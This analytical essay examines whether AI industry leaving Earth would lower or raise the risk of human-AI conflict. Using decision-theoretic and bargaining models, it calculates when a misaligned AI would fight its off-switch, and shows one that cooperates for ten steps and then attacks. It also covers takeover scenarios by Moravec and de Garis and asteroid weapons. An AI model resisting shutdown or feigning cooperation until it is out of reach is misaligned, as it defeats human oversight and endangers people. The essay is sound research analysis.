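So far, neither people nor machines are independent of Earth. Efforts to put data centres in orbit come closest. A startup called Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. A year later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites under the name Starmind. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin computing platform for space. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Google has booked a rocket for its own satellites.

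Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches a year. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice. Four cost models that Canales reviewed put computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times its cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX the licence. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch its first satellite and until 2040 to launch all one million, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). If it waited until the first deadline, it would then have to launch about 400 satellites a day to meet the second.

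Even the full fleet would be more an extension of Earth's economy than a diaspora. The FCC described satellites that process data "to be used back here on Earth", and their parts come from Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) gives about 120 kilowatts per satellite for the first design. At that rate, a million satellites would use about 120 gigawatts, or 0.6 per cent of the power humanity uses.

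SpaceX's long-range vision, which Ivliev also describes, comes closer to independence. Factories on the Moon would make solar panels and radiators, and an electromagnetic launcher would send AI satellites into deep space. But the chip factory that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026 is in Texas. Chips weigh very little, so a lunar industry could make 99 per cent of its own equipment by weight and still stop working a few years after the last delivery of chips from Earth.

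Ivliev sets out what a self-extending machine industry would need: AI that can plan for decades without supervision, robots that can build and repair, local mining, factories for critical components, computers that last for centuries and a way to launch probes to other stars. His heuristic estimate is that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this. If AI did most of the engineering, such an industry could come much sooner.

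People are further behind, as nobody has travelled much beyond the Moon. In February 2026, Elon Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to the Moon. He thought a self-growing city might take less than ten years to build there, compared with more than twenty on Mars.

A city on either would have to recycle its air and water and grow its own food. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) discusses an essay by the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, who compares the 3 to 10 hectares that typically support one person in an industrial country with the International Space Station, which has about as much room inside as a Boeing 747. Settlers could manage with less than 3 to 10 hectares each, because that area includes land such as forest to absorb the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, but it is unclear how much less. In Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona,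 eight people lived on about 1.3 hectares from 1991 to 1993, and the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in.

The settlers would also need factories for pumps, medicines and chips, and enough workers to run them. A small town's most practical option would be to give most of the work to AI, but then people who had left Earth to get away from AI would have brought it with them.

### Whether AI would want to go

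Plans for an exodus of machines assume that the machines would want to leave. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov questioned this in a 2026 article that Ivliev summarizes. He argued that as civilizations become more complex, they will hand more of their largest decisions to AI. In his view, people dream of crossing the galaxy mainly for prestige and romance, motives that a rational AI would not share. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar conclusion from biology. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes their argument that the later evolution of intelligence will not involve natural selection, so it need not be "aggressive or expansionist".

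But Lo and Zhao point out that natural selection can act on AI systems too. If one AI lineage in a thousand tends to spread and the rest stay where they are, descendants of that one will fill the distant places.

Ivliev's paper, from June 2026, is partly a reply to Popov. He agrees that an AI would have no use for flags and empires, but thinks that it would want backups, because a single accident could destroy everything it valued on one planet or around one star. It would send small probes with archives, tools and perhaps genomes, and they would be hard for anyone else to notice. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which humanity uses in just over two seconds. One launch a year for 10,000 years would provide a probe for each of the roughly 10,000 star systems he counts within 100 light years. Ivliev writes the condition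 for going ahead as

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at home, *V* is the value of surviving it and *c* is the cost of the probes. Since *c* is tiny, he thinks almost any risk at home is enough.

His energy figure is a minimum, because a probe also has to slow down when it arrives. More seriously, the formula assumes that a backup always works and never becomes a threat. Let *s* be the chance that the backup works when it is needed, and *r* the chance that it turns into a rival and destroys the original. The condition then becomes

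*p* × *s* × *V* > *c* + *r* × *V*

If *p* is 1 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent, the backup is worth 0.5 per cent of *V*. If *r* is above 0.5 per cent, the probes aren't worth launching, even if they take no resources to build. Ivliev wants to limit how far probes can multiply and to let their makers shut them down, but a shutdown order would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star. An AI that sent out copies of itself would also have to keep those copies aligned with its own goals.

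The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Olson quotes, argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to expand. It could use resources from elsewhere to plan better for that planet and defend it more strongly. Olson adds that this reason no longer applies at distances from which nothing can reach home.

All three accounts give little reason to hope that the machines will go away. Popov's AI sees little reason to leave. Ivliev's AI sends out copies but keeps the original where it is, and Bostrom's gathers resources from elsewhere to fortify its home. Mindplex's essay does have most of the machines leave, but doesn't explain why they would give up the Sun.

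## Whether a way out lowers the risk of conflict now

An exit option, a realistic chance to leave a relationship instead of staying or fighting, can affect the risk of conflict even if nobody uses it. An employee with an offer from another firm has less reason to quarrel with her boss. But a boss who hears about the offer may dismiss her before she can leave and take clients with her. Similarly, the prospect of an AI industry off Earth could calm relations between humans and AI, or it could provoke an attack years before the first factory opened.

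### When an AI would fight its off-switch

Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* works out when an AI that cares only about its own task would fight the people who can switch it off. The AI earns a reward *r* for each time step in which it runs. A reward one step away counts for a fraction *g* of its value, so a *g* close to 1 means a patient AI. While the AI is under human control, people have a chance *p* of shutting it down for good at each step. It can instead seize control at once, which ends the risk of shutdown but brings a loss of *C*.

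An AI that cooperates is still running after *t* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ᵗ. Adding up its discounted rewards gives

cooperating = *r* / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*))

An AI that confronts people pays *C*, earns nothing during the step in which it fights, and collects its reward undisturbed from then on:

confronting = −*C* + *g* × *r* / (1 − *g*)

With *r* = 1, *g* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore does better by confronting if *C* is below 48.75, which means it would give up almost half the value of its undisturbed future to remove a 1 per cent risk.

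Other values give very different thresholds. If the shutdown risk is one in a thousand, confrontation is worthwhile for the AI only if it loses less than about 8 by fighting. For a less patient AI, with a *g* of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10 per cent, the threshold is about 3.7. An AI with a *g* of 0.5 would not fight even if it lost nothing by fighting.

Saklakov claims that confrontation is almost always the best policy for a misaligned AI, because mathematicians have proved that most randomly chosen goals favour avoiding shutdown. His own examples don't support this, since the AI does better by cooperating in four of the six he tabulates. An AI can also prefer to keep running without being willing to do whatever it takes to avoid shutdown, and developers don't choose its goals at random.

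Several of his assumptions make fighting look better than it would be. The most important is that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *w* and that failure ends in shutdown. Confrontation is then worth 99*w* − *C*, so even when *C* is zero, it is worthwhile only if *w* is above 51 per cent. The model also has a single AI facing a single human authority, and *p* and *C* stay constant.

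The fixed *p* is awkward because Saklakov treats shutdown as a decision in the second half of his paper, where people who know that the AI would gain by fighting shut it down first. He says peace is possible only if the AI would lose by fighting and people can tell that it would. He notes that an AI that expects an attack has more reason to fight, since the attack amounts to a higher *p*, but he doesn't include this in the formula.

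### Potapov's third choice

In Saklakov's model, an AI can either obey or fight. Potapov thinks it has only these two options because the model includes just one planet. An AI that built its own industry elsewhere could move out of reach of the off-switch without harming the people who control it.

He expects this to happen in stages. The first factories off Earth would dig up their bulk materials locally and import precision parts, and later ones would make more of the parts themselves. His main example is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, many metals and possibly nuclear fuel. He thinks the project might take several decades to a century with much better robots.

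At first, the AI would depend heavily on Earth's factories, which would change three quantities in Saklakov's model. The cost *C* of a fight would be higher, because war would cut off imported parts when the project was most fragile. The reward *r* for cooperating would also be higher, because human industry is the quickest way to build a second industrial base. The shutdown risk *p* would fall as computers and power plants moved out of human reach. A patient AI is the most willing to fight in Saklakov's model, but with these changes it could have the most reason to wait.

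Potapov concludes that early cooperation can be a better plan than early confrontation, even for an AI that doesn't care about people. He doesn't formalise the argument, but suggests this could be done by adding a variable for the AI's dependence on Earth.

He also sees advantages for people. If they understand why the AI is cooperating, they have less reason to shut it down, and while it still needs parts from Earth, they can insist on inspections in return. But he concedes that people may be unable to promise to keep cooperating if they start to feel threatened, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't turn on them later.

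### An exit with numbers

Saklakov's formula can show how much depends on that concession. In this invented example, the AI needs *n* steps to get out of reach, and nobody can shut it down after that. If *x* stands for *g*(1 − *p*), cooperating is worth

(1 − *x*ⁿ)/(1 − *x*) + *x*ⁿ/(1 − *g*)

The first part is the reward the AI collects while people can still shut it down, and the second is the value of its safe future, discounted for the chance that it never gets there.

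If leaving takes 20 steps and everything else is as before, the AI has an 82 per cent chance of getting away. Cooperating is then worth 83.5 instead of 50.25, so the threshold for confrontation falls from 48.75 to about 15.5. If people relaxed, as Potapov hopes, and halved the shutdown risk, the threshold would fall further, to about 7.6.

Now suppose people see the AI preparing to leave, become alarmed, and raise the shutdown risk to 5 per cent a step until it has gone. Its chance of leaving drops to 36 per cent, and cooperating is worth only 41.2. The threshold rises to about 57.8, so the AI has more reason to fight than if it had no exit.

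| Time needed to leave | Shutdown risk per step | Confrontation pays if it costs less than | Odds that a free attempt would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 1% | 48.7 | 51% |
| 20 steps | 1% | 15.5 | 84% |
| 20 steps | 5% | 57.8 | 42% |
| 100 steps | 1% | 42.1 | 57% |
| 100 steps | 2% | 62.2 | 37% |
| No exit | 5% | 82.2 | 17% |

At any given shutdown risk, an exit makes fighting less attractive to the AI. It increases the AI's temptation to fight only if it leads people to raise that risk enough. If leaving takes 20 steps, they would have to raise it from 1 per cent to more than about 3.9 per cent. If leaving takes 100 steps, raising it above about 1.3 per cent is enough. If a step is a year, Potapov's estimate of several decades to a century covers most of the range from 20 to 100 steps. A slow exit therefore gives the AI only a weak incentive not to fight, and a slight increase in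 human suspicion would cancel it.

By the halfway point, the AI would lose less from a war because it would have factories that nobody on Earth could cut off. The threshold would also be lower, at about 8 with ten of the 20 steps left and the risk still at 1 per cent. But if the AI's losses from a war would be 60 at the start and 5 at the halfway point, it would cooperate for ten steps and then attack. People watching would be wrong to rely on those ten steps of good behaviour.

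### Why the two sides might not settle

People and AI would both do better to agree on terms than to fight, as would states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders still fail to reach a settlement that would spare them the losses of war.

Fearon accepted two explanations for why states fight instead of settling. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a side would later have reason to break the deal. He found a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, less convincing, because the parties can usually take turns or compensate each other. He considered several popular explanations inadequate. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they don't settle. Fear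 of a rising rival isn't enough either, because the rival has good reason to offer concessions while it is weak.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this theory to AI systems that are about as powerful as humans and have different goals. He thinks it explains little about much stronger systems, which would lose almost nothing in a fight and so would have little reason to bargain.

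Let *w* be AI's chance of winning a war and *d* the fraction of the prize that the war would destroy. AI will accept any share above *w*(1 − *d*), and humans will let it have any share below 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein's paper omits the first "1 −" by mistake.) As in the earlier fight over 100 units, the gap between these limits equals what the war would destroy, *d*.

**Hidden information** can close the gap, because each side uses its own estimate of *w*. Suppose AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while humans think they have a 70 per cent chance. If war would destroy 30 of 100 units, AI demands at least 56 and humans demand at least 49, a total of 105 when there are only 100 to divide. At that level of loss, war becomes unavoidable once the two sides' estimates of their own chances total more than about 143 per cent. If war would destroy only 10 units, the threshold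 falls to about 111 per cent.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect the two sides' estimates of their odds to differ. Developers test AI by counting correct answers, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into the odds of winning a war. The two sides have no earlier wars to learn from, and some weapons would affect only one of them. He also expects many people to be overconfident, because they will think of AI as a tool and see no need to bargain with it.

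A plan to leave gives each side more to guess about. An AI that meant to leave and one that meant to attack from orbit would both ask for rockets, mines and factories, and both would say they were leaving. People could inspect the cargo, but the AI's aims would be much harder to check. Saklakov cites results in computer science suggesting that verifying a complex AI's incentives could be infeasible even for someone with a complete description of it.

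**The commitment problem** can cause a war even if neither side is hiding anything. Suppose humans and AI have 100 units to divide now and another 100 in ten years. A war now would destroy 30 per cent of both amounts, and the winner would take the rest. Humans would have a 90 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 10 per cent chance once AI has its own industry in space.

Attacking now is worth 126 units to humans (0.9 × 140). If they wait, AI can give them at most the first 100 units now. In ten years, a war over the second 100 would be worth only 7 units to them, so they can't count on a stronger AI giving them much more than 7. Waiting is therefore worth about 107 units, which is less than attacking, so they attack.

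This is preventive war, an attack on a rising rival before it grows stronger, and it is bad for both sides. Peace would leave 200 units to share, while war would leave 140. If AI gave up all of the first 100 units and 40 of the second 100, humans would end up with 140 and AI with 60, compared with 126 and 14 after a war. AI would be willing to promise this, but ten years later it would have no reason to hand over the 40 units, and humans can foresee that.

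A smaller shift in power would not lead to war. If humans expected an even chance in ten years, they could count on 35 units then and 135 in total, so they would wait. They would attack only if they expected their chances to fall below about 37 per cent. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) found that large and rapid shifts in power were behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

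Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems improve quickly and sometimes in jumps. He compares the situation to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift. In other cases, the shift comes from what the two sides are fighting over. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, for instance, has a military advantage in the next dispute, so a deal over them is hard to keep. Goldstein puts an AI's off-switch and its freedom to improve itself in this category, and an independent industry in space belongs there too.

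He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve causes a limited shift in power. This seems too pessimistic, since humans in the example above can live with a limited shift.

An AI that leaves quickly spends less time at risk of shutdown, so it is less tempted to fight. But a quick departure also shifts power quickly, which gives people more reason to attack. As Goldstein notes, Fearon later argued that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift. The rising side can make concessions along the way, for example by sending energy or medicines to Earth with each new factory, so the other side never has to rely on a promise about the distant future. But a gradual departure would also give frightened people more years in which to shut the AI down.

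Potapov would answer that an AI with the solar system to build in won't want the second 100 units, so humans would keep them without needing any promise. In the example, humans do better by waiting if they put the chance of this above about one in five. That is a low threshold, but it treats defeat as a loss of units. Suppose instead that humans care only about survival, that losing a war at either date means extinction, and that an AI which still wanted the Earth would go to war for it. Attacking now gives humans a 90 per cent chance of survival, so waiting would be better only if they were at least about 89 per cent sure that the AI would leave them alone.

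*The Causes of War*, a university lecture, lists "costs of peace" as another cause of war. People who shared a planet with a dangerous AI might have to guard against it indefinitely, and a single war can seem less of a burden than that. They could stop guarding if the AI left and they trusted it to stay away, but without that trust they would have to watch space as well as Earth.

### Borders

Goldstein also considers how bad a war would get. Enemies often limit their wars without a treaty by not crossing an obvious line, such as a river or the use of nuclear weapons. He models this as an assurance game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. With his payoffs, a side does better by choosing limited war only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

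He worries that humans and AI would have few such lines. AI may have no cities, civilians or land of its own, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's. Many data centres are in or near cities, where an attack on them would also kill people. He therefore suggests giving AI a territory, and mentions Antarctica. He also recommends more trade with AI, backed by property and contract rights, so that both sides have more to lose from conflict.

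Moving machine industry to the Moon could make war less deadly for people and, for that reason, easier to start. A clear border between humans and machines might help keep a war away from people's homes. But mixing the two populations also deters attack, because strikes on the machines would endanger people nearby. A government that would never bomb a data centre in the middle of its own capital might be quite willing to bomb one on the Moon.

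### Attacking before the builders get away

In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (2001) expected people to go to war with each other before superintelligent machines existed. He called the machines "artilects", the people who want to build them "Cosmists" and their opponents "Terrans".

In de Garis's scenario, a series of accidents turns the public against intelligent machines, and one country after another bans further progress until the Cosmists have nowhere on Earth to go. He considers letting them found their own state on Earth, but thinks that other countries could easily destroy it in a first strike. So a few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order. The distance gives them time to see missiles coming and escape to other asteroids. They also develop weapons to deter an attack, such as tiny self-copying machines that would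 eat the Earth's plants.

De Garis has the Terrans say that their "fears will not be reduced with distance," because machines that had killed their makers could still come to Earth. The Terrans plan to spy on every colony and destroy any that declares independence.

De Garis's later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, makes the timing clearer. The Terrans must act before the machines exist, because afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists understand this too, so they arm themselves first. This is an extreme form of Powell's problem, because the builders would have to make promises on behalf of minds that they haven't built yet and couldn't control.

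The evidence for de Garis's forecast of billions of deaths is much weaker. He extrapolated from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, but no war since 1945 has come close to that trend. He also believed that humanity would split about evenly, because his audiences did when he asked them to vote at the end of his talks. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are a poor sample of humanity, and he expected most people to side with the Terrans in a real crisis.

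The secrecy and the weapons in his story would also frighten people who did not object to the machines themselves. A colony that left openly and let inspectors in would look less threatening, but it would have to trust the inspectors, who could stop the project at any time.

People who imagined such an escape disagreed about whether war would follow at once. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a short mailing-list post by the computer scientist Hal Finney (1997) about an interview with de Garis, contrasts his view with Hans Moravec's. Both pictured the builders escaping from an Earth that their opponents controlled. Moravec expected a temporary period of stability, in which the AIs in space would leave the Earth alone while their abilities matured. De Garis expected the Terrans to go after the builders, who would then have to develop weapons as fast as they could. In terms of the earlier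 example, the risk of shutdown stays the same in Moravec's scenario but rises in de Garis's as soon as the Terrans see someone leaving.

Governments could also act like the Terrans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of rivals striking first before one state develops superintelligence. If a country's AI were about to become independent in space, rival countries might bomb the launch sites and chip factories that supplied it, which would still be on Earth and within easy reach of ordinary missiles.

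### Peoples who could leave and peoples who could not

Human history offers some evidence about the effects of having a way out, since some peoples had open land to move to and others didn't. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro used this difference in 1970 to explain how the first states arose.

Carneiro compared the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru. Villages in the Amazon fought often, usually for revenge, captives or prestige, but a defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm there as before. On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in dozens of short valleys, each enclosed by mountains, desert and sea. Once the good land was full, villages began to fight over it. The losers had nowhere to go, so they stayed as subjects and gave up part of their harvest as tribute. In this way, villages grew into chiefdoms and then kingdoms, until a single empire ruled the whole region.

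He thought the valleys of the Nile, the Indus and the Tigris and Euphrates had hemmed people in the same way. Neighbours could also hem people in, as deserts did. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela and Brazil, villages in the middle of the territory, surrounded by other villages, were larger and fought harder than those at the edge, and their headmen had more authority.

Later archaeology has made the contrast less sharp. Caral, a large ceremonial centre built near the Peruvian coast over 4,000 years ago, shows little sign of warfare, so conquest may not explain how complex societies began there. Aerial surveys have revealed networks of large settlements in parts of the Amazon that scholars once thought held only scattered villages. Critics also point out that early Mesopotamia was not tightly enclosed, and that many enclosed valleys never produced a state. Some scholars think people accepted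 rulers because the rulers organised irrigation or trade. Being hemmed in probably helped conquerors in some places, but it was not the only route to a state and did not always lead to one.

Even if Carneiro was right, his theory gives limited support to the hope that an exit would prevent war. The Amazonian villages had plenty of room and fought anyway. The open forest changed what happened to the losers, who moved elsewhere instead of coming under the victors' rule.

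The people who left were also the weaker side, and leaving didn't make them more dangerous, whereas leaving Earth probably would make an AI more dangerous. Settlements of escaped slaves are a closer comparison, because slave owners lost valuable labour when people escaped and feared that the settlements would raid plantations or encourage others to follow. Colonial forces in Brazil attacked the largest, Palmares, for decades and destroyed it in the 1690s. The British also fought such settlements in Jamaica, but mountains made pursuit very difficult, and they signed treaties with two communities in 1739 and 1740 only because they couldn't defeat them.

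If machines can leave Earth and most of its eight billion people cannot, those people are in the position of the Peruvian farmers. The farmers survived defeat because their conquerors wanted the crops they grew. An AI that could do without human labour would have no such reason to keep people alive. Because it could leave, it would also have less to lose by harming them, as with the algae that could move to new jellyfish.

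## Whether separated civilizations would leave each other alone

Step 3 of the argument treats separation as permanent. The roboticist Hans Moravec was happy for machines to leave Earth, but he expected them to come back.

### Moravec's wildlife

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) pictured Earth in about 2050 as a retirement home for humanity. Robot companies do all the work, and their taxes pay almost everyone a pension. Voters control the companies by writing the law into their software, along with a duty to act together against any company that breaks it. People may turn themselves into machines only if they leave Earth, and they receive a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

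Companies go to space too, partly to escape the taxes on large and dangerous plants and partly to run research projects too big for Earth. A small "seed" colony lands on an asteroid, grows by using the local ore and sunlight, and radios new designs to its parent company, which still has to please human customers. The trouble starts when a parent company fails and leaves its colony on its own. Moravec called such a colony "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" in *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview for Wired.

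In his paper, Moravec calls these orphans, and the people who became machines, "Exes". Nobody supervises them, so the laws in their software matter less with each redesign. They compete, use up the material and sunlight around them, and spread towards Earth. Moravec told Platt that humanity wouldn't last long after that, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". He also expected the machines to re-create people later in simulations, out of interest in their own origins.

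Nobody in this story sets out to destroy humanity. The Exes settle most of their conflicts by compromise, because cheating permanently damages their reputations and because, as Moravec told Platt, two machines that fight waste energy and leave their remains for a third to eat. But this reasoning protects only those who could seriously weaken an attacker. In the paper, an Ex that falls behind its neighbours will probably be eaten, and Moravec thought the same might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on "slow Earth" before converting. If Earth's economy doubles every 20 years, and an industry in space a thousandth of its size doubles every year, the space industry catches up in less than 11 years and is more than 1,000 times as large after another 11.

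Machines that ran short of matter would have a much stronger reason to return to Earth than machines that ran short of light. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light but contains about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system, while the entire asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. The machines would have other places to try first. Mercury is uninhabited and has about a twentieth of Earth's mass, which is enough to build an enormous number of solar collectors. Moravec's ending would happen only if growth continued after the empty planets were used up and no Ex was both willing and able to protect Earth.

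He suggested that the law-abiding companies on Earth would defend the planet from threats in the solar system, but he also said those companies would grow more slowly than the machines they were guarding against.

### From difference to first strikes

Competition for material brings Moravec's machines back to Earth. Two critics of space settlement expect fear to have a similar effect, even between civilizations with plenty of room. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark skies* (2020) that colonies on other worlds would themselves severely threaten human survival. His book inspired a 2018 paper in the journal Futures by the philosopher Émile Torres, who summarized it in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018).

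Both wrote mainly about the descendants of human settlers. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) points out that the book mentions the risks of advanced AI but spends little time on what AI would mean for its argument. Still, each of the argument's four premises can be applied to humans and machines.

**Settlers grow apart.** Torres expects natural selection and, much sooner, technological changes to bodies and brains to split humanity into species with different emotions, languages and religions. These species would find it hard to understand one another's intentions, and some might doubt that others were conscious. The result is what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each side's defences look to the other like preparations for an attack, so both arm themselves even if both want peace. Humans and AI could reach this point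 without centuries of isolation because they are different kinds of mind from the start.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to Torres in the same journal, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that people will also grow more varied if they stay on Earth, where an aggressor can reach its victims much more easily. He adds that the worst massacres in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. He also expects minds that are no longer biological to be more peaceful, because the natural selection that made humans aggressive would no longer shape them.

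That last point conflicts with another part of his reply, where he imagines one AI that wants only to make paperclips and another that wants only to make spaceships. He argues that the spaceship builder would win any contest and fill the universe with its values, so we should not expect to meet every possible kind of mind equally often. This is natural selection among machines, and it favours the ones that expand. Moravec also expected selection to remain "the final arbiter" among his Exes.

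**Distance prevents a common authority.** The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a government fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation, and that only a powerful state, which he called Leviathan, can stop them. Torres thinks no government could do this across interstellar space. A message to the star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. Police sent in response to a message would therefore arrive about a century after the crime, too late to deter anyone.

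Ćirković accuses Torres of treating very different distances as if they were the same. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, and Ćirković compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires. He argues that only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. This criticism is fair if the settlers are people. Spain governed the Philippines for more than two centuries by letters that took months to arrive, and a Spanish governor could not do very much before the next ship came in. But a machine that thinks thousands of times faster than people could do a great deal in the time a signal takes to travel between Mars and Earth.

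**Weapons grow stronger.** Torres mentions redirected asteroids, giant lasers and even particle accelerators that might destroy the universe, and says that defences have often lagged behind new weapons. The 2018 paper also refers to weapons that could destroy galaxies. Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, calls such weapons bad science fiction, though he accepts that much smaller ones could be used in space. Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least ten million years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Sun-like stars entirely into energy. Weapons that can ruin a single planet are enough for the argument, and they are far more realistic.

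**Fear could lead a civilization to strike first.** Countries with nuclear weapons deter one another by threatening to retaliate. Torres thinks this would fail among billions of species, because a victim could not tell who had attacked it. A civilization might then strike a neighbour that had done nothing, because the neighbour could become dangerous later and could not convincingly promise otherwise. But if all the people lived on Earth and a single machine civilization lived elsewhere, there would be only one suspect. If the machines had split into many rival lineages, it would again be difficult to identify the attacker.

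In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher reads Torres's argument as concluding only that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolation makes war less likely, since Hobbes's cycle of violence needs scarce resources and a visible rival who might take them. He asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He also observes that people who act on remote but terrible possibilities are the most likely to attack first, so arguments like Torres's could encourage the behaviour they warn against.

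Danaher's reply is strongest for settlers who never hear from each other and want nothing the others have, and weaker for a machine industry a few light minutes away that grows a thousandfold in a decade.

### The deflection dilemma

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro explained this problem in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1994), at a time when some American weapons scientists wanted to prepare nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids. They put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilization at about one in 5,000 for the next century.

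Even if a deflection system removed all of that danger, building it would make people less safe if the chance of somebody using it to cause an equally bad impact were more than one in 500,000 each year. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was probably much higher than the natural risk. They recalled that Hitler, near the end of the war, ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive, and wrote that a threat of retaliation was unlikely to stop such a man.

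Sagan and Ostro advised searching for asteroids but waiting to build a deflection system until somebody found one on a collision course, since that would probably leave decades to prepare. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, as they may give only a few months' warning. Astronomers have since found more than nine in ten of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of these is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. This makes waiting safer, but someone could also use the list of known asteroids to choose one as a weapon. Sagan and Ostro expected that, of the roughly 100 large ones then known, about one a century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. At the same rate, a complete list of 2,000 would provide one every five years.

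In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid 160 metres wide to change its path, the first real test of the technology. Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, doubts that one state on Earth would drop a large asteroid on another, because the dust would darken the sky over both and make the attack an indirect form of suicide. He thinks this would change once people lived on Mars or among the asteroids, since they would not suffer the consequences.

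A direct objection to separation as a route to peace is that a party living on Earth has a selfish reason not to wreck its climate, and loses that reason once it moves away. Machines built to withstand cold and darkness would have less self-interest in protecting the climate even before they left.

Earth is also a poor place to fight from. Lifting one kilogram off the planet for good takes about 63 megajoules, five times as much as lifting it off Mars. A kilogram that falls to Earth from far away releases at least that much energy when it lands, about 15 times as much as a kilogram of TNT. A planet also cannot change course, and anyone can predict where it will be on a given day centuries from now. Whoever can move large objects freely around the solar system can therefore threaten everyone who lives on a planet without any technology made for war, because the machinery miners would use to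 bring asteroids to their factories would be enough.

### Why asteroids make bad weapons

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives the most detailed reply. Asteroids are slow, easy to see and usable only once, and they destroy whatever the attacker might have wanted to capture. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, one would take 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, by which time the dispute might be over. The essay quotes analysts at RAND, an American research institute, who found that an attack would take months at best and that much cheaper weapons of mass destruction are readily available. An advanced civilization would also have better weapons, such as lasers that it could aim and reuse.

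Founders Pledge also argues that deflection is easier than aiming, because a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. An asteroid passing through a random point inside the Moon's orbit would hit Earth only about once in 3,600 times, though gravity would raise the odds somewhat. Sagan and Ostro had accepted that aiming was harder, but not by orders of magnitude. An attacker also doesn't have to rely on chance, because it can push the asteroid, measure its new path and push again, just as a defender would.

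Much depends on who pushes the asteroid last, and when. Ten years before impact, a sideways push of 2 centimetres a second is enough to move an asteroid by the radius of the Earth. A month before impact, the push would have to be about 2.5 metres a second, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that a single push of more than about 1 metre a second would break the asteroid apart. A defender therefore has a large advantage if it watches from the beginning, but very little if it first notices the asteroid a month before impact.

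Fin Moorhouse once wrote in a guide for the careers charity 80,000 Hours that deliberately deflecting asteroids toward Earth could be the greatest threat to the planet from space this century. The guide was revised in December 2024 to take account of Founders Pledge's arguments. Those arguments are persuasive for the near future, when everyone who could move an asteroid lives on Earth. The essay accepts that the risk may rise if humans or AI settle the solar system, because some settlements would be much harder to hit than Earth and a few might be willing to destroy a planet. It still expects them to prefer other weapons, so Earth could be in danger even if no one deflects an asteroid.

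### Attack and defence across space

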